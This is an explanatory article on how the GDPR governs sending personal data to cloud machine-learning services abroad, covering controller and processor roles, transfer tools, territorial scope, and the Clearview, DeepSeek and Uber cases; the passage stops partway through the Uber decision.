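# Data protection law and the transfer of personal data to cloud machine-learning services abroad

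## What rules apply when personal data is sent abroad to a machine-learning service?

European data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people, including information that leaves Europe. The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Every country outside the EEA is a "third country". Many of the machine-learning services that European organisations use belong to companies in the United States and other third countries. A hospital that uses a model to summarise its letters, or a shop that puts a chatbot on its website, may therefore be sending personal data abroad without realising it.

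The GDPR's general rules apply, because it has no chapter on machine learning. Article 3 places some foreign companies directly under the regulation, and Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50) puts conditions on the organisation that sends the data abroad.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a French insurer has 200,000 transcripts of customer-service conversations and wants a language model that answers customers the way its staff do. It sends the transcripts to a US cloud provider, which uses them to fine-tune a model, meaning that it continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. The insurer's contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary, and the provider's support engineers work in India, so four countries are involved before any customer uses the model.

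### What the service receives

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Indirect identification is enough, so a transcript without a name is still personal data if it contains a policy number that can be traced to the customer. The customer and the employee who took the call are both "data subjects" of that transcript. The definition excludes facts about companies and dead people. Some of what people tell an insurer, especially about their health, belongs to the special categories of data that Article 9 protects more strictly.

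The regulation applies to the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything one can do with it, including collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing it. An engineer in India who opens a transcript on a screen is processing it, even if no copy reaches an Indian server.

A machine-learning service can receive personal data during training, fine-tuning and inference. Training a model from scratch uses the largest collections, drawn from web pages, public repositories, partners and the developer's own holdings. Fine-tuning files, like the insurer's transcripts, come from the customer. During inference, when the finished model runs on new input, the service receives prompts. A prompt contains what the user typed and anything the customer's software attached, which for an insurer could be the caller's whole claims history.

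The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) describes what happens to a prompt. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree common guidance. Isabel Barbera, an outside expert, wrote this document, and its views are not necessarily the board's.) The user types the prompt, the provider's interface passes it to the model, the model computes a response on the provider's infrastructure, and the response is sent back to the user. At the computing step, the provider may log both the prompt and the response to find errors or judge quality. Logged conversations can later be added to a training set, often after some filtering or anonymisation, and so can users' ratings of answers.

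Many systems also search the web, look things up in outside databases or call other companies' tools while answering, and each call may send part of the prompt to another recipient. Filters that screen prompts and answers are sometimes language models themselves, and systems that act as agents may keep a memory of earlier sessions. So besides the location of the main server, the insurer would have to ask where the logs are, whose tools the service calls, and from which countries staff can open the files.

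Using a language model does not necessarily raise these issues. Barbera distinguishes services that run on the provider's machines from models that the customer downloads and runs itself. With a downloaded model, the original developer often has no access to the customer's data. If the insurer had fine-tuned such a model on its own computers in Lyon, most of the questions about foreign transfer would not have arisen.

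### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

The GDPR divides responsibility by role. A controller is the person or body that determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or jointly with others. A processor is a separate body that processes the data on the controller's behalf. A processor engaged by another processor is commonly called a sub-processor. In the example, the insurer is the controller and the Irish subsidiary is its processor. The US parent is a sub-processor if it runs the servers, and an Indian group company that employs the support engineers would be another.

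Article 28 requires a written contract between controller and processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, including instructions about sending data to third countries. It must keep the data secure, submit to audits, and delete or return all the data when the service ends. It may not engage a sub-processor without the controller's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each change of sub-processor so that the controller can object. The contract with each sub-processor must impose the same duties, and the first processor stays fully liable to the controller for a sub-processor's failures. If a support engineer in India leaks the insurer's transcripts, the insurer can hold the company in Dublin liable.

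These roles depend on what each party does. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the terms of a contract can help to identify the controller but do not always settle the question. The EDPB also assesses roles separately for each processing operation, so a company that alone decides the purposes and means of one step in a chain is the sole controller of that step, whatever its role in the others. If a processor oversteps its role by determining purposes and means itself, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing.

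That is why a cloud provider can be both a processor and a controller of the same data. It is a processor while it fine-tunes the insurer's model on the insurer's instructions. If it also keeps the transcripts to improve a model that it sells to other customers, it becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. It then owes a controller's full duties to the people whose data is in the transcripts.

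The boundary between controller and processor is harder to place here than in plain file storage, because the provider of a machine-learning service designs much of the processing. In *AI system development* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats a company that builds a system for a customer as a processor if the customer determines both the purpose and the techniques. If the customer only names a goal and the company designs the system, the company is the controller. The CNIL's more detailed guidance counts the hardware, the software and their security among the "essential means" that a controller decides. Read literally, that would make many cloud providers controllers, since few customers choose any of those things. It also fits poorly with the EDPB guidelines, which let a controller leave practical aspects of implementation to its processor.

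According to the EDPB, a provider that supplies the infrastructure and has no purpose of its own remains a processor, and being paid for the service does not count as such a purpose. Barbera suggests that providers of hosted language models may be hard to treat as processors because they own the model. But ownership seems to matter less than whether the provider keeps the customer's data for its own ends, which Barbera believes most such providers do.

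### Two routes abroad

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to companies with no establishment in the Union if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The Irish subsidiary is covered because it operates from Ireland.

Chapter V places duties on the sender of the data, called the exporter; the recipient is the importer. Article 44 allows a transfer to a third country only if the controller and the processor meet the chapter's conditions, which also apply to onward transfers, for instance from the United States to India. The stated aim is to prevent transfers from undermining the level of protection people have under the regulation. Either a controller or a processor can be an exporter, so the Irish subsidiary may be one when it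 passes the transcripts to its parent. The regulation does not define "transfer", but the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) give three criteria, all of which must be met.

The law regulates the foreign recipient indirectly, by making the European sender answerable for choosing it. This is practical because a French insurer has an address, a bank account and a regulator in France, while a company in California or Bangalore may have none of these there.

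Chapter V applies in addition to the rest of the regulation. Even if the transfer complies with Chapter V, the insurer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 for using the transcripts to fine-tune a model, and must limit the data to what that purpose requires.

### The order of the transfer tools

Exporters have to try the transfer tools in a fixed order, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission sets out in *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*.

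- **Adequacy decision (Article 45).** If the European Commission has decided that a country, or a territory or sector within it, protects personal data adequately, data may flow there as it would within the EEA.
- **Appropriate safeguards (Articles 46 and 47).** Without such a decision, the exporter must supply protection itself, usually through standard contractual clauses (SCCs), which are model terms that the Commission has adopted, or through binding corporate rules, an internal code that a multinational group has had its data protection authority approve.
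- **Exceptions (Article 49).** If neither is available, a transfer can still go ahead in specific situations, such as when the individual has explicitly consented after a warning about the risks, or when a contract with that person or a legal claim makes the transfer necessary.

Adequacy decisions are the easiest tool to use, but they cover a small part of the world. In *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*, the law firm Freshfields put the share at 9.2% of people outside the EEA in October 2025, counting partial decisions. The United States decision is partial because it covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. For most organisations that cannot rely on an adequacy decision, the Data Protection Commission regards standard contractual clauses (SCCs) as the most relevant alternative. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment,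 exporters that use SCCs must also check whether the law of the destination country makes the clauses ineffective.

The insurer may well need two transfer mechanisms. If the US provider belongs to the Data Privacy Framework, the transfer to the United States can rest on an adequacy decision. Freshfields tre​ats India as a country without an adequacy decision, so access from there would need separate safeguards. The exceptions in Article 49 would hardly help. Asking everyone in 200,000 conversations for explicit consent is unrealistic, and the fallback for an exporter's "compelling legitimate interests" covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people.

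Articles 48 and 50 in Chapter V are not transfer tools. Under Article 48, a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, although the exporter may have another ground in the chapter for complying. Article 50 tells the Commission and the data protection authorities to develop cooperation with other countries on enforcement, but it gives them no power over anyone abroad.

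### Who enforces the rules

Each EU member state has at least one independent data protection authority, such as the CNIL in France or the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, these authorities can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to change or stop its processing, and impose fines. They can also order the suspension of data flows to a recipient in a third country, which may harm a business that relies on a foreign service more than a fine would.

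When a company's processing spans several member states, one authority takes the lead, normally that of the country where the company has its central administration in the Union. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadlines. The EDPB's decision binds the lead authority, which then has a month to issue the final decision.

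In the example, the CNIL would handle a dispute about the insurer's own conduct, and would do so alone if only people in France are affected. The DPC would probably lead on a complaint that the provider had used transcripts for its own models, provided the Irish subsidiary is the provider's headquarters in the Union. The customer does not need to work out which authority is responsible, because Article 77 lets people complain to the authority where they live or work, or where the infringement took place.

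A company can challenge an authority's decision in the courts of that authority's country. An individual can sue a controller or processor directly, usually in the courts where he or she lives, and claim compensation for financial or non-material damage. If the insurer and the provider are both responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the individual for all of it and can recover the other's share afterwards. The EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the regulation means, and it can strike down the Commission's adequacy decisions.

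The maximum fine depends on the rule broken. Violations of the transfer rules fall in the higher tier, capped at €20 million or 4% of the undertaking's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so the cap for a group with a turnover of €100 billion is €4 billion. Failing to put a proper Article 28 contract in place falls in the lower tier, capped at €10 million or 2%. The authority must make each fine proportionate, considering factors such as how serious the infringement was, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately.

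## When does the GDPR bind a machine-learning company outside the EU?

A data protection authority can fine a company only for processing that the GDPR covers. For a company outside the EU, this depends on the tests in Article 3. Article 3(1) covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union. Article 3(2) covers companies without an establishment there if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union or monitoring their behaviour there. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019), these tests apply to each processing activity and not to the company as a whole. The GDPR may therefore cover a developer's chatbot for users in the EU but not its chatbot for users in Brazil.

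Three invented businesses illustrate how the article applies. One offers a chatbot in German from abroad, another copies European web pages to train a model, and the third runs a cloud service that does only what its clients instruct.

### An establishment in the Union

A foreign company has an establishment in the Union if it carries on some real activity there through stable arrangements. A branch or subsidiary is enough, and the EDPB thinks a single employee or agent may be enough for an online business. A company does not have an establishment in the Union merely because people there can open its website.

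The processing must also take place "in the context of the activities" of the establishment, which need not handle any data itself. The EDPB's example is a Chinese online shop that processes all its data in China but has a marketing office in Berlin. The office helps make the shop profitable in Europe, so the processing of data about EU sales is "inextricably linked" to the office, and Article 3(1) applies. The same would be true of a chatbot company with a sales team in Berlin, but not of one whose only Berlin employee works solely on products for other markets.

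Whether the GDPR applies is harder to determine when a developer trains on scraped pages and sells the resulting model through an EU office. The office could not sell the model without the training, so the two seem inextricably linked. But the EDPB warns against applying Article 3(1) to processing with only the remotest connection to an EU office, and the training may have ended before the office opened. If the link is close enough, Article 3(1) covers everyone in the data, including people outside Europe. The EDPB applies it, for example, to a French company's car-sharing app that works only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

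The EDPB assesses a cloud host and its client separately. A host in Spain that works for a Mexican retailer must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, including those on security, breach notification and transfers. If the retailer deals only with customers outside the Union, choosing a Spanish host does not by itself bring it under the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a Mexican developer could rent servers in Spain to train a model on Mexican customers' data without taking on a controller's duties under the GDPR.

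### Offering a service to people in the Union

Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR may bind a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there. Their nationality is irrelevant, but they must be in the EU when the company makes the offer.

The offer must be intentional. In another of the EDPB's examples, an Australian news service accepts only subscribers with Australian phone numbers, and a subscriber keeps using it on holiday in Germany. The GDPR does not apply, because the company aims its service at the Australian market. But a US start-up whose city-mapping app covers Paris and Rome is targeting people in the Union, even if most of its users are American tourists.

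*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives local language and local currency as possible evidence that a company intends to offer goods or services to Europeans, and adds that an accessible website is not enough. The EDPB's other signs include advertising aimed at a member state, paying a search engine to bring in customers from the EU, and using a domain such as ".de". It weighs these signs together because one alone may prove little.

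Use of German is therefore good evidence that a chatbot company in California means to serve customers in the EU, but weak evidence for one in Zurich, where German is the ordinary language of business. A chatbot's replies are also harder to interpret, because a language model trained on enough German text will answer in German whether or not its developer ever thought about German customers. A German sign-up page, prices in euros or an advertising campaign in Austria would be better evidence, because each would reflect a decision by the company. If a few of these signs are present, the case for applying Article 3(2)(a) to users' prompts seems strong, although DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a chatbot used in Europe, has maintained that EU law did not apply to it.

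### Monitoring behaviour, and the Clearview case

Article 3(2)(b) covers processing related to monitoring people's behaviour, as far as the behaviour takes place in the Union. The GDPR does not define monitoring. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mentions tracking people on the internet, "including potential subsequent use" of techniques for profiling them. Tracking cookies are the standard example of monitoring.

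The fullest judicial test of this limb is the UK Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), which interprets both the EU GDPR and the version the UK kept when it left the EU. Clearview AI is an American company that has left fines from EU authorities unpaid. Its software copies photographs of faces from public websites, together with captions, links and profile names. A machine-learning algorithm turns each face into a set of numbers, called a vector, and the system stores similar faces close together. A client uploads a photograph and receives the closest matches from a database of tens of billions of images. The clients are police forces, security agencies and private contractors in the same fields.

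In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had (Ashfords, *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, 2026). Clearview had no office in the UK. A few British clients had tried the service in 2019 and 2020, making 721 searches, but by the time of the fine its clients were in the United States and other countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Clearview challenged the ICO's findings and its jurisdiction, and the courts considered jurisdiction first.

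The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It held that Clearview's processing satisfied Article 3 because it was "related to" monitoring by its clients, even though Clearview did not monitor anyone itself. The ICO lost because of Article 2(2)(a), which excludes processing in the course of an activity "outside the scope of Union law". The tribunal put the work of foreign police and security services, and Clearview's processing for them, in that category.

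#### Foreign state clients

The Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling on 6 October 2025. It read the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) as covering matters that the EU's member states have reserved to themselves, not the activities of foreign governments or their suppliers.

All sides agreed that the GDPR did not apply to Clearview's foreign government clients. Clearview argued that its own processing was so bound up with theirs that regulating the company meant regulating them "by the back door". Its counsel described a client's upload and Clearview's search as two sides of the same coin. The judges answered that the client and the company did separate tasks one after the other, as in any transaction involving an exchange of electronic data. Much of Clearview's processing had also taken place before any client uploaded anything.

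State immunity can protect a private company that acts as a state's agent. But Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and the tribunal found no authority for extending immunity to an independent commercial supplier. This part of the decision looks hard to overturn, because Clearview's immunity argument required it to be inseparable from its clients, which contradicts the independence it needed for its argument on monitoring.

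#### Passive monitoring

The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal and found that Clearview itself monitored people's behaviour. Clearview had argued that monitoring requires somebody to watch or analyse behaviour, and that its staff could not see the data and its system sorted faces rather than conduct. The ICO's counsel replied that a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby is monitoring people even if nobody ever plays the recording. The judges agreed, because the hotel makes the recording so that someone can look at it if needed.

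They also thought that sorting by face supported the ICO's case, because anyone who wants to follow people's behaviour will file the material by person. One man's file in evidence contained police mugshots and photographs of him with the same child over time, performing a particular song, drinking, and with a handgun tucked into his clothes. All of it was searchable before any client had asked about him.

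The tribunal accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour would probably not amount to monitoring. Clearview had also analysed, sorted and stored the data so that clients could use it later. It is unclear which other services this reasoning covers. A search engine also copies pages in advance so that somebody can later look up a person, although it does not file the pages by person.

#### Monitoring by somebody else

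The Upper Tribunal's second reason for jurisdiction was that processing by one controller can be "related to" monitoring by another. This reason would hold even if Clearview did no monitoring itself. Clearview's counsel conceded that this reading was tenable, and that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the matter. But she argued that courts should prefer the narrowest reading of a law that applies abroad. The judges rejected this argument because Article 3(2) expressly applies abroad.

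Clearview also objected that a supplier cannot know what its clients do with search results. But its marketing presented the service as a tool for investigating people, so it knew in general how clients would use it.

#### The appeal

The ICO won on three of its four grounds. It lost on the British trial searches, which it had not properly argued before the First-tier Tribunal. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law, which neither tribunal has ruled on. On 19 December 2025, before the First-tier Tribunal could decide, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on jurisdiction, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

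The Court of Appeal heard Clearview AI's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the grounds as described by Privacy International, a charity that intervened in support of the ICO. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, the appeal fails. If not, the court must decide whether Clearview's processing relates to monitoring by its clients. The court will need to decide whether working for foreign states takes Clearview outside the law only if the processing does relate to that monitoring. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported that the company told the court that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business. As of early December 2026, no judgment had appeared.

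Whatever the court decides will not bind courts in the EU. The Upper Tribunal noted that the EU Court of Justice had never considered how Article 2(2)(a) applies to foreign states.

### Does scraping for training count?

The law firm Slaughter and May thinks that, after the Upper Tribunal's ruling, other scraping of Europeans' data to train AI "may well" count as monitoring. The argument has some force, because scraping is automated and continuous and happens whether or not a human looks at the result, and none of that kept Clearview outside the GDPR. The fact that the pages are public does not exempt the developer either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a legal and technical study of a large web-scraped dataset called CommonPool, points out that the GDPR protects personal data whatever its source.

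Still, the ruling seems to support a narrower conclusion. A developer that collects text to teach a model German grammar and general knowledge does not usually file the text by person, and does not collect it so that clients can investigate anyone. The EDPB likewise asks whether the controller collects and reuses data about someone's behaviour for a specific purpose. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* says that whether the GDPR covers companies outside the EU depends on whether their particular use amounts to monitoring or to offering a service. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) similarly says that academics with no link to the EU may come under the GDPR if they analyse the behaviour of individuals there.

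The difficult cases are in between. A developer is closer to Clearview if it scrapes social media profiles and sells a model that can assemble an account of a named private person, particularly if it advertises that ability. If the Court of Appeal rejects the finding on passive monitoring but keeps the one on clients' monitoring, a scraper's position may depend largely on who its customers are.

A developer can also come under Article 3(2)(a) if it offers the trained model to people in the EU. Its scraping is then arguably "related to" that offer, since the model could not exist without training data. But the article refers to offering services "to such data subjects", which could mean that the people whose data is processed must also be the people offered the service. On that reading, Article 3(2)(a) would not protect a German whose blog is in the training set but who has never encountered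 the model. In *Soriano*, an earlier English case about American news publishers, Lord Justice Warby noticed this possible restriction but proceeded on the broader reading because nobody had argued for the narrower one. The Upper Tribunal's expansive view of "related to" also favours the broader reading, but its case was not about training data.

A developer has the best argument that the GDPR does not apply to its scraping if it has no EU office, no European users and no files on individuals, but few commercial developers of general-purpose chatbots would meet all three conditions for long.

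### A host that only follows instructions

Article 3(2) covers processors as well as controllers, which some organisations tend to forget, according to Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* (2019). Because a host does not choose whom to target, the EDPB asks whether its processing relates to its client's targeting. In one example, a Canadian developer's app monitors people in the Union, and a US company maintains and optimises the app for the developer. The GDPR applies directly to both. It would also apply directly to a US cloud host that stored the German chatbot's conversations.

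The outcome is different if the client is in the EU. The EDPB describes a Finnish research institute that uses a Canadian processor for a study of Sami people in Russia. The institute must bind the processor by an Article 28 contract, so the processor is subject to the GDPR's obligations only through that contract. A foreign host may therefore owe more under the regulation itself when it works for another foreign company than when it works for a European one. The contract must contain much the same duties, which narrows the difference in practice. But an authority can enforce the GDPR directly against a host bound by the regulation itself, while a breach by a host bound only by contract is mainly a matter between the host and its client.

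### The representative in the Union

Under Article 27, a company covered by Article 3(2) must appoint a representative in writing, in one of the member states where the people whose data it processes are located. The duty applies to processors too. It does not apply to public bodies, or to occasional processing that is unlikely to put people at risk and involves no large-scale use of sensitive data. A company whose chatbot has regular German users could hardly claim the exception for occasional processing. A company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined under the GDPR's lower tier.

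Authorities and individuals can write to the representative instead of pursuing the company abroad. The representative also keeps a record of the company's processing. However, appointing a representative does not give the company an establishment in the Union, and the EDPB says that only companies with an establishment there can have a lead authority. The chatbot company may therefore have to deal with the German and Austrian authorities separately.

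Under the EDPB's final guidelines, as the Swiss site datenrecht.ch summarises them, a representative is not liable in the company's place. It answers only for breaches of its own obligations, such as keeping the record and giving an authority the information it orders. An authority can address a fine against the company to the representative, but it has to collect the money from the company. This was less clear before the guidelines, because Recital 80 says that representatives "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply, which could be read to mean that they pay its fines.

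## Which data flows to a foreign machine-learning service count as transfers?

The GDPR can bind a foreign company that never receives a transfer in the legal sense. If a woman in Hamburg types her symptoms into a Californian company's chatbot, Article 3 may bind that company, but nobody has made a transfer. If her doctor types in the same symptoms, the medical practice has probably made a transfer and needs one of the tools in Chapter V.

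Little case law defines a transfer, so in practice the definition comes from the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that adopted them also investigate and fine companies.

### The three conditions

A data flow is a transfer only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The GDPR covers the exporter, which is a controller or a processor, for the processing in question.
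2. The exporter sends the data to another controller, joint controller or processor, or makes the data available to it in some other way.
3. That recipient is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR already binds it. (An international organisation also counts, wherever it is.)

An exporter can be outside Europe. If Article 3(2) covers the Californian chatbot company, the company becomes an exporter when it passes the Hamburg woman's prompts to a separate processor, even if that processor is also in California.

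Making data available is a broad concept that, in the EDPB's examples, includes creating an account, accepting a request for remote access and handing over the password to a file. Showing personal data on a screen abroad is enough, so a transfer can take place without any copy leaving the EU.

A transfer requires the exporter and the recipient to be separate bodies. If an employee of a Polish company opens its database while on a business trip abroad, there is no transfer, because the employee is part of the company. Two companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors, in which case data passing between them can be a transfer.

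A person who hands over her own data is never an exporter, because the GDPR distinguishes data subjects from controllers and processors. When cookie data leaves from a visitor's own browser, however, the EDPB regards the website's operator as the one transmitting it.

The condition about the recipient's location is purely geographical. The EDPB takes this approach because a company abroad may have to obey local laws that conflict with the GDPR, such as laws on government access to data, and because European authorities may struggle to enforce the regulation against it.

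### The conditions applied to machine-learning services

The table applies the conditions to the French insurer from the earlier example and to some other common cases.

| Flow | Exporter | Importer | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer uploads transcripts to the provider's Irish subsidiary | None | None | No |
| The Irish subsidiary passes them to its US parent | Irish subsidiary | US parent | Yes |
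| Engineers at an Indian group company open files on the subsidiary's EU servers | Irish subsidiary | Indian company | Yes |
| An employee types client data into a US company's chatbot | The employer | US company | Yes |
| A consumer types her own data into a chatbot whose provider has no EU establishment | None | None | No |
| A foreign developer scrapes public web pages | Probably none | None | Probably not |
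| A Spanish cloud host returns data to its Mexican client | Spanish host | Mexican client | Yes |
| A company runs a downloaded model on its own computers in the EU | None | None | No |

The insurer's upload to the Dublin subsidiary is not a transfer if nobody outside the EEA can access the files, even though an American company owns the subsidiary. If the subsidiary later gave transcripts to a US authority, that disclosure would be a transfer, and the EDPB expects the insurer to consider this risk before choosing the provider. The insurer also shares responsibility for any transfer from the subsidiary to its parent, because the subsidiary acts on the insurer's behalf.

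The support engineers' access from India is a transfer because a separate company employs them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission likewise treated remote access by staff in China as a transfer in its 2025 decision against TikTok. It is less clear whether access would be a transfer if the Irish subsidiary itself employed an engineer who lived in Bangalore. The EDPB's reasoning about the Polish employee suggests that it would not, but that employee was only on a business trip, and a company that relied on the same reasoning for a permanent support team would be taking a risk.

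A law firm becomes an exporter when a legal assistant pastes a client's letter into a US company's chatbot to shorten it, perhaps without anyone else at the firm knowing. (If the firm's contract is with the chatbot company's Irish subsidiary, the analysis is the same as for the insurer.) It is uncertain whether a transfer requires knowledge or intent. *Contribution to the public consultation on the Guidelines 05/2021*, by the legal researchers Drechsler and Yakovleva, asked the EDPB to settle this. They read the draft guidelines as requiring neither, but pointed out that the EU's Europol Regulation defines a transfer partly by the sender's knowledge or intention. The final guidelines do not address the point. A firm that has banned such chatbots could therefore argue that the assistant's act was not its own, though it would also have to explain why its systems allowed it.

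A consumer who pastes personal data into a foreign chatbot for private purposes makes no transfer, even if the data is in a friend's email, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. A freelance translator who pastes in a customer's contract is a controller, and so an exporter. A shop that puts a foreign company's chatbot on its website is probably an exporter too, because it chose to put the chatbot there, even though customers' words may go straight from their browsers to the foreign servers, as cookie data does.

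**Scraping.** A foreign developer that scrapes web pages collects the data itself, so the only possible exporter is the website's operator, who made the pages public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on a website is not a transfer to a third country if the site's host is in the EU. The EDPB cites the judgment without saying whether it still holds, and gives no example about scraping. If it does hold, Chapter V does not apply to most scraping. According to an EDPB text on web scraping, republished by Europrivacy, a developer covered by Article 3 would still need a legal basis under Article 6 and, for sensitive data, an exception under Article 9(2). Such a developer would also be an exporter if it passed the scraped pages to another company in a third country, such as a labelling contractor.

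The EDPB applies Chapter V when a Spanish host returns data to a company outside the EU, even if everyone in the data lives outside the EU. A host that processes data about Mexicans for a Mexican company therefore needs a European transfer tool to send the data back. This follows from the three conditions, but it does little for anyone in Europe.

When an organisation downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives none of the data. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that this is true even of DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. But if the organisation runs the model on servers rented from a US cloud company, it has to check again whether the conditions for a transfer are met, with the cloud company as the possible importer.

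### Is direct collection a transfer? The DeepSeek dispute

When Europeans use DeepSeek's own chatbot, their prompts go to its servers in China. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), Meike Kamp, declared this an unlawful transfer when she asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany. According to her press release, DeepSeek passes users' data to "Chinese data processors" and stores it in China, in breach of Article 46(1) of the GDPR. China has no adequacy decision, and its authorities have extensive rights of access to companies' data. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that it gave German users' data protection equivalent to the EU's.

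Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, shares the concern but thinks the commissioner used the wrong part of the GDPR. DeepSeek had no European subsidiary that exported data to a head office. Users gave their data directly to a Chinese company, which was the sole controller from the start. The first example in the EDPB's guidelines has the same structure. Maria, in Rome, orders a dress from a foreign online shop that has no EU presence but targets EU customers, and the EDPB concludes that Chapter V does not apply. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) puts the criticism more gently, suggesting that some authorities may have conflated different legal frameworks.

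The guidelines favour Christakis's view of the flow from the user to DeepSeek, but the commissioner also mentioned processors. In the EDPB's next example, the shop Maria orders from hires a separate company outside the EEA to process orders, and passing her details to that company is a transfer. DeepSeek is likewise an exporter if it gives prompts to another Chinese company for processing, even though the data never leaves China.

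There is some evidence that DeepSeek has passed users' data to another company. The press release names no processor, but Christakis reports that DeepSeek blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology after South Korea's regulator intervened. According to Christakis and Raj, Italy's authority wrote to two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, as providers of the chatbot. Data passing between these two companies could also be a transfer. Since February 2025, DeepSeek's privacy policy for Europe has mentioned both "direct provision" and a "transfer". Christakis accepts that some transfers may take place, but regards direct collection as the main flow.

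Even so, a finding about processors would support only part of what the commissioner said. Her objections to Chinese law apply equally to prompts that DeepSeek keeps on its own servers, so users would face much the same risk if DeepSeek stopped using outside processors, even though there would no longer be a transfer.

The commissioner may be right that direct collection counts as a transfer. Article 44 does not expressly require two separate parties, and one could argue that DeepSeek's app gathers the data on a phone in Germany and then exports it to China. But the safeguards in Article 46 are mostly arrangements between an exporter and an importer, and DeepSeek cannot sign standard contractual clauses with itself. In May 2025 the commissioner told the company to withdraw its apps, stop the transfers or meet the legal requirements for them. On this reading of Article 44, DeepSeek would have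 had almost no way to meet those requirements while it kept the data in China.

#### The duties that remain

Christakis thinks that the GDPR still applies to DeepSeek. The company needs a legal basis for using the data, and it must limit that use to stated purposes, inform users and respect their rights. It must also keep the data secure under Article 32, and it needed a representative in the Union, whom it appointed only in late May 2025.

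According to the EDPB, the security duty requires a controller that collects data directly from people to consider the risk of disproportionate access by a foreign government, and the controller may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully process the data in that country. It should normally also tell people that it will process their data outside the EU. The Berlin authority could therefore have challenged storage in China without calling it a transfer.

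A case under Article 32 would have been harder to make, because the authority has to argue what level of security is appropriate to the risk. To prove an unlawful transfer, it only has to show that the transfer took place without an adequacy decision, safeguards or an applicable exception. Breaches of Article 32 also fall in the GDPR's lower tier of fines, although a serious security failure may also breach Article 5, which is in the higher tier.

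### Direct collection with an EU subsidiary: the Uber decision

Uber made much the same argument about direct collection, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, rejected it. In July 2024 the authority fined Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States without safeguards. Its decision, *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), gives the facts.

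The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of 172 drivers. To work for Uber in the EEA, drivers had to sign a contract with Uber B.V. in the Netherlands. They then entered their details in an app, which sent this information directly to the servers of the parent company, Uber Technologies, in the United States. The data included locations and identity documents and, in some countries, criminal records and health information. The two companies were joint controllers, which Uber did not dispute.

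The authority also examined how Uber handled drivers' requests under the GDPR, such as requests for a copy of their data. Software in the United States handled most requests automatically. In early 2023, Uber B.V. staff handled about 25 a month manually, using a browser to search the American systems. Uber acknowledged that their search terms travelled from the EEA to the United States.

The two Uber companies had standard contractual clauses until August 2021, when Uber removed them. According to Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues (2025), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €290 Million*, Uber relied on a Commission document indicating that the clauses were not appropriate for an importer already subject to the GDPR. Uber had no other transfer tool until it joined the Data Privacy Framework in November 2023.

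#### Why the authority found a transfer

Uber argued that the drivers, who cannot be exporters, gave their data directly to the American company. It said that the authority had to look at how the data actually moved, and that being a joint controller did not mean Uber B.V. had made the data available to anyone.

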